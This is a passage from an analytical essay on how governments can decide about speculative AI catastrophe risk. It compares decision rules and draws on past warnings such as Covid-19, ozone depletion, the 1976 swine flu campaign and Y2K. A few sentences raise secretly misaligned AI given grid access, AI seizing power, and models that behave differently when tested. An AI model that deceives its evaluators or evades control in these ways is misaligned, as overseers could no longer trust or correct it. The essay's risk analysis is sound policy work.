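A critic of single probabilities might also reject the 50% chance that restriction backfires. The government could then treat success and failure as separate possibilities without saying how likely each is. If the risk is 5% and restriction backfires, the total rises to $260 trillion, $107 trillion more than with preparation. The greatest regret from preparation is still $63 trillion, so preparation is again the choice under the regret rule, and also under the worst-case rule.

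Doubt about what a policy does can therefore matter more than doubt about the risk. If restriction works as intended, it remains better than preparation even when the estimated risk falls from 5% to 0.4%. But at a risk of 5%, a 37% chance that restriction backfires is enough to make preparation better. A government that worked only on improving its forecasts of catastrophe could miss the more important question of whether its restrictions would work. The AI Futures Project could fairly reply that nobody has shown a backfire to be that likely, and that a carefully negotiated treaty might be much safer than a licensing law in one country.

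### Good enough across the range

Engineers and policy analysts often face what they call deep uncertainty, where they can list several possible futures but not say which are more likely. Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed a method for such problems called Robust Decision Making. Analysts run a computer model many times with different assumptions and look for a policy that does reasonably well in most of the results, rather than the best policy under one forecast.

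Mogensen and Thorstad describe a climate policy study from 2000 in which Robalino and Lempert used the method to compare a carbon tax, subsidies for cleaner technology, and a combination of the two. Robalino and Lempert tested the policies under 1,611 sets of assumptions and worked out when each did best. The combination was preferable if severe climate damage and certain failures of standard economic assumptions were both at least moderately likely. Policymakers could use this result without agreeing on exact probabilities. The break-even points in the two-measure example serve the same purpose on a small scale.

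The method also suggests robust satisficing, which means choosing the option that is good enough over the largest part of the range. Someone has to decide what counts as good enough. If a government accepts any total up to $100 trillion, restriction passes at every risk up to 5%, as long as it works as intended. Preparation fails above about 3.3%, and doing nothing fails above about 2.9%. If the government accepts up to $200 trillion, all three options pass across the whole range, so the rule does not distinguish between them.

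Lempert and his colleagues usually measure success by regret, partly because leaders don't want to look foolish afterwards. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed standard, especially for catastrophes. If the Earth became too hot for life, that would be a catastrophe even if nothing could have prevented it. But regret in the technical sense would be zero, because no available policy would have done better.

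They defend the rule by comparing it with approval voting, in which each voter can support several candidates. The alternative, choosing whichever measure is best over the largest part of the range, resembles an election in which each voter has one vote. Two similar candidates can then split the vote and let a less popular one win. Satisficing with a fixed standard avoids this because two similar measures can both meet the standard at the same probability.

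"The largest part of the range" is harder to define. When restriction works as intended, it is the best measure if the risk is above about 0.37%, which covers 93% of the distance from 0.001% to 5%. But if every tenfold increase counts equally, restriction is best over only 31% of the range and preparation over 57%. If the government then divided preparation into two rival programmes, each best over half of that 57%, restriction would have the largest share. A fixed standard prevents the splitting but doesn't settle which scale to use.

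Choosing a scale looks much like deciding how likely each part of the range is, which the rule was supposed to avoid. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest in reply that if the evidence supports only the range as a whole, no figure within it is the correct one, so weighting the figures does not mean saying how likely each is to be correct. They are unsure how many people this will persuade.

The British Society for the Philosophy of Science's *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* asks whether methods like Lempert's define a right decision or are only useful procedures. If they are only procedures, people should judge them by their results. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that the methods are too new to have a long-term track record.

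### Resilience and no-regret policies

Some philosophers doubt that one formula can describe sensible caution. *There is no core to precaution* makes this argument and points instead to the varied practices used in navigation. Narayanan and Kapoor's policy of resilience is also a collection of practices. They borrow the idea from Marchant and Stevens, who contrast resilience with risk analysis and precaution, both of which depend on identifying dangers in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor think such approaches suit AI poorly, because it is hard to know what a system will do before people use it. They want to limit the damage when something goes wrong, and also to make damage less likely after a shock, such as the theft of a powerful model.

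They divide their proposals into four groups and call the first three "no regret" policies. The last column of the table shows how each group looks to someone who expects superintelligence and fears losing control of it.

| Aim | Measures | If superintelligence is a serious danger |
|---|---|---|
| Protect society in general | Support for a free press and fair labour markets | Little direct help, but no obvious harm |
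| Build knowledge and capacity | Research on risks, transparency from developers, expertise in government, public understanding of AI, international cooperation, more trust between AI researchers | Helps |
| Detect and resist harm | Early warnings, incident reports, protection for researchers and whistleblowers, defences against known risks, incentives for defenders to use AI | Mostly helps |
| Spread AI and control over it | Competition, open model release, wide access to AI for defence, several regulators instead of one | Could make a dangerous system harder to control |

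The AI Futures Project already supports several measures in the second and third groups. One measure in the third group, encouraging power companies to use AI against hackers, is less safe than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. It makes the grid more secure if the AI systems are reliable, but it gives them access to the grid if they are secretly misaligned. People who worry about deception would therefore want the companies to use simpler or closely monitored systems.

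The measures in the fourth group are not no-regret policies, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge by listing them separately. Banning open release is not one either, because it could leave defenders without useful tools. A government could delay the release of a particular model while outsiders test it, but even that would have a downside if the model proved harmless.

Calling a policy "no regret" also ignores its price. In the two-measure example, preparation loses $6.6 billion if the risk is one in a hundred thousand, and the full $10 billion if there is no risk. It becomes a no-regret policy only if it brings at least $10 billion of other benefits, for example by preventing fraud or ordinary cyberattacks. This is plausible for incident reports and better computer security, but less so for research on controlling a superintelligence, which would have few other uses if nobody ever built one.

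Resilience also has a more basic limit, because nobody can recover from extinction. It helps against extinction only if people can stop a disaster early, or if smaller failures come first and lead them to improve their defences. The AI Futures Project expects much less time for this than Narayanan and Kapoor do.

### Dangers that nobody has listed

All of these rules assume that people know roughly what might happen. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that this assumption fails for advanced AI. Doctors may not know how often a new medicine will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is. Some of the disasters AI could cause are ones nobody has thought of. Carpenter and colleagues therefore divide disasters into those that people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those known to God alone. They want people to imagine as many of the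 last group as possible before they happen.

Their model is an exercise that the US Treasury runs for insurers. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The Treasury specified the street corner, the time of day and the wind direction, and asked insurers to estimate their losses. No such attack had happened, but each company could use the details to work out which of its customers would make claims.

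For AI, one team would write equally detailed stories about possible catastrophes. A separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate how likely each story was and how much damage it would do. An agency would combine these estimates with evidence from real incidents, publish the result and ask for a new story. The agency would repeat this process as long as another round seemed likely to be worth its cost.

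For each kind of disaster, the agency would multiply its expected frequency by its average damage. If the underwriters think a certain kind of AI disaster would happen once in 50 years on average and cost $500 billion, the expected loss is $10 billion a year. Suppose analysts who studied only past disasters had a 20% chance of thinking of this one. On average, they would miss $8 billion of the $10 billion. Carpenter and colleagues find that the method has its greatest advantage early on, before other analysts imagine the same dangers.

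The advantage depends on the quality of the underwriters' estimates. In the basic model, their mistakes about damage cancel out on average, but nobody can check this for disasters that have never happened. The Treasury exercise is also easier, because insurers mainly estimate losses and do not have to say how likely the attack is. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about extinction forecasts would also apply to the underwriters' probabilities.

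Carpenter and colleagues think the method could also reduce exaggerated fears, because different people would write the stories and judge them. The writers might describe an AI that starts a nuclear war, and the underwriters might conclude that it was almost impossible. But if the underwriters are not sceptical enough, a single vivid story could push the estimated loss high enough for a government to ban or delay a technology without good reason. In a footnote, Carpenter and colleagues mention the opposite danger, that people who have examined many scenarios may become too confident that they have thought of everything.

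The stories can be useful even when the probability estimates are poor. Carpenter and colleagues want writers to include at least one point where someone could have prevented the disaster. In one example, a terrorist uses AI to make a nerve agent and attacks the New York subway. A government that studied the story could arrange for AI companies to report suspicious requests and for the police to watch laboratory supplies. It would still have to decide whether these precautions were worth their cost, but it would have specific measures to compare.

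## How past warnings about untested dangers turned out

A government that cannot settle on a probability or a decision rule might look at whether people in the past who heeded warnings that lacked direct evidence did better than people who dismissed them. A fair test would take a list of warnings drawn up before their outcomes were known and sort them into four groups.

| | The danger was real | The danger was not real |
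|---|---|---|
| People heeded the warning | They prevented some or all of the harm | They paid for protection they did not need |
| People dismissed the warning | They suffered harm they could have reduced | They saved the cost |

People are more likely to remember warnings that came true than warnings that didn't. After a disaster, journalists and official inquiries look for people who warned of it, and they usually find someone, but nobody holds an inquiry when a predicted disaster doesn't happen. Suppose experts issue 1,000 warnings, of which ten are true. If historians remember eight true ones and eight false ones, warnings will seem to come true half the time, although only 1% of them do.

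Successful prevention causes the opposite mistake, because it looks like a false alarm. If engineers strengthen a dam and it survives a flood, the people living below it can't tell from its survival whether the old dam would have held too.

Even a complete table of past warnings would not be enough to decide which kinds to heed, because ignoring a true warning can do much more harm than heeding a false one. A precaution that costs $1 million and prevents a loss of $20 million is worth taking if more than one warning in 20 is true. A government could therefore be right to heed a kind of warning that is nearly always false.

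### Covid-19 in early March 2020

The AI Futures Project takes its main historical example from economist Tyler Cowen's Bloomberg Opinion column of 3 March 2020, *Bill Gates Is Really Worried About the Coronavirus. Here’s Why*. Cowen divided the people arguing about the new virus into "growthers" and "base-raters". Growthers looked at how fast it was spreading. Some scientists thought that cases were doubling about every seven days, and there were then roughly 10,000 confirmed cases outside China. After ten weekly doublings, there would be ten million.

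Base-raters asked how often such a thing had happened before. SARS and Ebola had largely died out, and the influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968 were long past. Base-raters accepted that the curve was exponential but doubted that it would continue, even if they could not say exactly why. Cowen noted that Philip Tetlock's research often favours this approach, though base-raters had failed to anticipate the financial crisis of 2008. He did not know which camp was wiser, but admitted that he was growing more concerned.

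The growthers were right. Most Western governments waited until the middle of March or later to close schools and businesses. The World Health Organization estimates that about 15 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have died in normal years. The $16 trillion estimate of the American cost, mentioned earlier, includes economic disruption as well as illness and death. People still disagree about how much good the longer closures did.

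The base-raters were wrong partly because of the past cases they chose. SARS infected about 8,000 people before health workers contained it. By 3 March Covid-19 had infected more than 90,000 people in over 70 countries, so it was no longer comparable to the outbreaks that had died out. A different reference class, such as influenza pandemics, would have supported the opposite conclusion. Years earlier, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch had written that experts considered an influenza pandemic virtually certain within decades. He asked why the American plan provided antiviral drugs for less than 1% of the population when the World Health Organization recommended enough for 25%.

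Outsiders' foresight about Covid-19 is easy to exaggerate. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the AI Futures Project's reply, had contrasted official sources that got Covid-19 wrong with clever people online who got it right. In Slate Star Codex's *Open Thread 152* (2020), he reported readers' objections that some independent epidemiologists had also been right early, and that many of the people he praised had raised the alarm only in late February or early March, when parts of the press were doing so too.

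### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, were drifting up into the stratosphere. Sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine, and each chlorine atom could destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone. Because ozone shields the Earth from ultraviolet light, the likely result was more skin cancer. Nobody had observed any ozone loss from CFCs. They based the warning on laboratory chemistry, a calculation, and measurements showing that CFCs were accumulating in the air.

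In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences judged the theory sound and estimated that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 7% of the ozone. It advised the government to wait up to two years for better evidence before regulating. The United States then banned most CFC spray cans from 1978, as did Canada, Sweden and Norway. This was fairly cheap, because manufacturers could use propane, butane or a simple pump instead. Most other countries did less, and refrigerators and foam factories everywhere kept using CFCs.

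The academy's estimate of ozone loss rose to about 16% in 1979, then fell to between 2% and 4% by 1984, and much of the political urgency disappeared. In March 1985 governments signed a convention that committed them to research but not to any cuts in CFCs. Two months later three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone above their station had fallen by about a third compared with earlier decades. No model had predicted this, because the modellers had left out reactions that occur on icy clouds in the polar stratosphere. In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to halve production of the main CFCs, while scientists were still confirming the cause of the ozone hole. The US Environmental Protection Agency put the American cost of the agreement at roughly $21 billion and the benefits at more than $3 trillion, mostly from preventing skin cancer deaths.

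Ozone depletion is the best example among the four cases of a real, unprecedented danger that people acted on before they had direct evidence. But the early action was partial, and countries agreed to worldwide cuts only after the ozone hole was discovered. The scientists who were right about the danger also gave warnings that did not come true. Meadows (1992) mentions one from January 1992 of a massive ozone hole over the Northern Hemisphere.

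### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

In early 1976 an unfamiliar influenza virus infected recruits at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey. One soldier died, 13 fell ill, and blood tests suggested that as many as 500 had caught the virus. It resembled the strain thought to have caused the 1918 pandemic, and almost nobody under 50 had antibodies against it. Health officials searched elsewhere in New Jersey, at other army camps and abroad, but found no further spread between people.

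On 10 March a committee of outside experts met at the Center for Disease Control (CDC). According to *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), most members privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2% and 20%, but none gave a figure at the meeting. Three days later the CDC's director, David Sencer, completed a memo that called a pandemic "a strong possibility". When the health secretary, David Mathews, asked for the probability, an official answered, "Unknown." Mathews reasoned that this had to mean more than zero, and that no politician could later tell voters that the chance had seemed too low to act on. The same day he wrote to the budget director that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans.

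Mathews had merged two uncertainties, whether the virus would spread and whether it would be as deadly as the 1918 virus. Neustadt and Fineberg point out that a 2% chance of a 2% chance is very small (one in 2,500). Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, said that the CDC had deliberately played down the comparison with the 1918 pandemic. But the second fact listed in the memo was that a related virus had killed 450,000 Americans in that pandemic.

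President Ford asked Congress for about $135 million to vaccinate everybody. Health workers vaccinated some 45 million people in ten weeks. During the campaign, doctors began to report cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disorder that can cause paralysis. According to *Vaccine Hesitancy*, a later review, there was about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or some 450 in all, though subsequent research has not always confirmed the link. The government stopped the campaign in December because of these reports. The pandemic never came. The federal government and the states had spent about $125 million, and lawsuits probably cost another $100 million.

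The warning was false, but that does not mean heeding it was a mistake. The 1968 pandemic, the milder of the previous two, killed about 33,000 Americans. At $10 million a life, that is a loss of $330 billion, and a 2% chance of it is an expected loss of $6.6 billion. Sencer and Millar put the programme's direct cost at less than $500 million in 2006 dollars. On these figures, even the least worried adviser should have supported the vaccination programme.

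Whether to give people the vaccine immediately was a separate decision. One adviser, Russell Alexander, asked when the government should stop preparing to vaccinate everybody and stockpile the vaccine instead, but nobody answered him. Sencer's staff had already dismissed stockpiling, because immunity takes two weeks to develop after vaccination and air travellers could carry the virus across the country in that time. The virologist Edwin Kilbourne, the leading advocate of vaccination, still defended the decision decades later in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*.

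In *Reflections*, the closing chapter of their book, Neustadt and Fineberg argue that the government could have made the vaccine and waited for a trigger that everyone understood, such as a second outbreak of a certain size. Some sceptical state officials told them that their states could have vaccinated their populations within two months of such a trigger. Waiting would have saved little of the roughly $100 million budgeted for vaccine, but it would have avoided the side effects and the lawsuits. Space agencies had agreed on similar triggers years before anyone saw the asteroid YR4.

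One of the advisers, Reuel Stallones, explained the committee's logic with a table much like the one above. In his table, a programme protected health if a pandemic came and did no harm to health if it didn't. Going without a programme caused avoidable suffering only if a pandemic came. This reasoning is sound only if an unnecessary precaution does no significant harm, and the cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome that followed injections show that it can.

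In 2020, people who forecast from base rates underestimated the new coronavirus because recent outbreaks had faded. Past cases misled people in the opposite direction in 1976, when Kilbourne and others expected a flu pandemic that never came. They expected it partly because epidemics had arrived in 1946, 1957 and 1968, exactly eleven years apart, and because every new strain scientists had previously identified had caused a pandemic.

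### The Year 2000 problem

Programmers had long saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many computers would read the year 2000 as 1900. Nobody doubted this mechanism, and engineers found faults when they tested individual machines by moving their clocks forward. But they could not test what would happen if banks, power stations and telephone networks all failed in the same week. The US Commerce Department estimated that Americans spent about $100 billion on repairs.

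Little went wrong on 1 January 2000. An American system for processing spy satellite data failed for several days, and a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. Sceptics concluded that the danger had been exaggerated, noting that Italy, Russia and many small businesses had started repairs late or done little, and had come through almost as well. Defenders of the repairs answered that these places depended less on linked computers and used software that manufacturers had already corrected for customers elsewhere.

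The answer also depends on what people would have done otherwise. If nobody had repaired anything in advance, engineers would still have fixed each system as it broke, which would have cost little for a payroll program but been dangerous for a hospital. If repairing the most important tenth of systems would have prevented most of the harm, then the warning was true but much of the money was wasted. Nobody has settled this. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, the European Environment Agency regarded the Year 2000 problem as a possible false alarm to study later. The agency's next report did not include it.

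### Attempts to count false alarms

That next report, published in 2013, included the best-known attempt to count false alarms, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They collected 88 cases in which critics had complained of needless regulation, mostly of chemicals, foods and medicines. They counted a case as a regulatory false alarm only if an authority had acted to reduce a suspected risk, not just funded research on it, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist.

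| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 |
| Nobody regulated the suspected risk | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms were the swine flu campaign, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, the slow approval of food irradiation, and the planting of extra maize in 1971 to offset a crop disease that did much less damage than expected. Saccharin causes bladder cancer in rats through a process that does not seem to occur in people, but regulators could not have known this when they required the labels. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced.

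Four out of 88 is a misleadingly low rate of error, because most of the 88 cases cannot show whether regulators were right. Hansen and Tickner classed only 32 cases as either a real risk or a false alarm, and four of those, or one in eight, were false alarms. If half of the unsettled cases also proved false, the figure would be 20 out of 48, or about 42%. Neither figure measures how often regulators erred, because Hansen and Tickner counted a risk as real whether or not anyone had regulated it. The 11 unregulated alarms include the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Large studies found no such link, so health agencies were right to reject the warning, and the case is evidence against heeding every warning.

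The count of real risks is also open to dispute. Hansen and Tickner based it on an earlier paper, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Cox objected in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007) that the earlier paper's criteria could label a risk "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. According to Cox, the paper sometimes treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as facts and ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently but stand by the overall result.

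They also say that false alarms are rare compared with dangers that governments ignored. Their evidence cannot support this comparison, because the two sets of cases come from different searches. The European Environment Agency describes most of the cases in its reports as warnings that nobody acted on. For the first report, in 2001, its editors also asked industry representatives for examples of false alarms but received no suitable ones. Neither those case studies nor the critics' 88 complaints were a representative sample of warnings.

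The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky reached nearly the opposite conclusion. For his book *But Is It True?*, students without scientific training read the research behind dozens of environmental scares and found none as serious as campaigners had claimed. In *Balance in the Earth*, a review for The New Republic, the historian Alan Brinkley reports that Wildavsky made a concession only on CFCs, agreeing that unrestrained growth in emissions was unwise but doubting that ozone loss would do much harm. Brinkley objects that Wildavsky chose his cases selectively, leaving out air and water pollution, whose dangers nobody could deny. Wildavsky's finding that no credible evidence supported fears of global warming has also held up poorly.

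Acid rain shows how the two studies could disagree so widely. Wildavsky thought it did little damage except in a few places, such as some high-altitude forests. Hansen and Tickner classified it as a real risk because it had damaged sensitive forests, especially high-altitude ones in the eastern United States. They agree about much of the damage but differ over how bad it must be before a warning counts as true. The same problem would arise with AI if misaligned systems caused several serious accidents but never threatened humanity. Historians could then disagree about whether today's warnings were correct or hysterical.

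Allan Mazur came closer to a fair test by starting from warnings instead of outcomes. He took 31 public controversies about technology and health from 1948 to 1971, which another researcher had already listed, and checked them a generation later. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book, reports that 18 (58%) were valid and 13 were not. Warnings were more often valid when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution rather than from a government agent or a citizens' group, and when the news was not already full of other scares. The amount of publicity made no difference. Mazur studied only warnings that became controversial, so the 58% does not apply to warnings in general.

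More recently, researchers have mostly studied whether governments apply precaution consistently. Garnett and Parsons (2017) examined 15 European Union laws and court decisions and found no clear standard for how much uncertainty or danger justified precaution. They also cite a comparison of 100 risks in which neither Europe nor the United States was always more cautious. Neither study checked how often the warnings came true.

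### Whether Covid-19 is a fair comparison for AI

The AI Futures Project uses Covid-19 to argue that dismissing speculative risks belongs to "a class of reasoning error which tends toward catastrophe". It anticipates the objection that it picked one example and ignored scares that proved unfounded, such as the 1910 fear that gas from the tail of Halley's Comet would poison the air. It replies that it is only asking people to use the best tools available for making decisions under uncertainty.

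This answer is good enough for part of the argument. If a rule lets governments ignore any danger that still depends on unproven assumptions, one disaster is enough to show that the rule can fail. But a single case cannot show that an error tends toward catastrophe, because that is a claim about how often it does so. Along with Covid-19, the table would have to include Halley's Comet and the fears that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere or that a collider would destroy the Earth.

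The group also describes the base-raters differently than Cowen does. The group says they thought the risk too speculative to worry about because nobody had proved that the virus could spread as easily outside China as inside it. Cowen says they relied on the frequency of past pandemics. Those pandemics are a reference class, which Narayanan and Kapoor say is missing for AI. Cowen's column is therefore better evidence that people can choose the wrong reference class than that they wrongly dismiss dangers that have no reference class.

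A pandemic is not a speculative risk by Narayanan and Kapoor's definition. The AI Futures Project replies that people treated Covid-19 as one at the time, and that commentators kept saying there was "no evidence" it could cause a pandemic. That criticism of the commentators is fair, and it shows that people can mistake a familiar danger for a speculative one, which is a reason to be careful with the label. But it doesn't show how a government should treat a danger that really has no precedent.

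People who waited for certainty about Covid-19 in March 2020 became certain within weeks, but at the growth rate Cowen reported, cases doubled every week they waited. Waiting could be dangerous for the same reason if AI systems began to improve themselves as quickly as the AI Futures Project expects. But the growthers were extrapolating infection, the thing they feared. People who extrapolate the abilities of AI systems still have to argue separately that more capable systems would seize power and that nobody could stop them.

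The ozone layer is a closer comparison, because the danger was new and the case for it began with a theoretical mechanism. It offers some support to both sides. Governments that banned spray cans in the 1970s acted before anyone had seen the damage, as the AI Futures Project would want. They also started with a cheap measure while research continued, much as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. The reassuring 1984 estimates of ozone loss were wrong because of a reaction that nobody had thought to include.

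Even the CFC comparison has limits. Chemists could measure each step of the process separately, and CFCs behave the same way whether or not anyone is testing them, while an AI model may behave differently when tested. The damage also built up slowly enough for a late response to work, and scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level in about 2066. There can be no historical record of a dismissed warning about human extinction that proved true, because nobody would have survived to write it.
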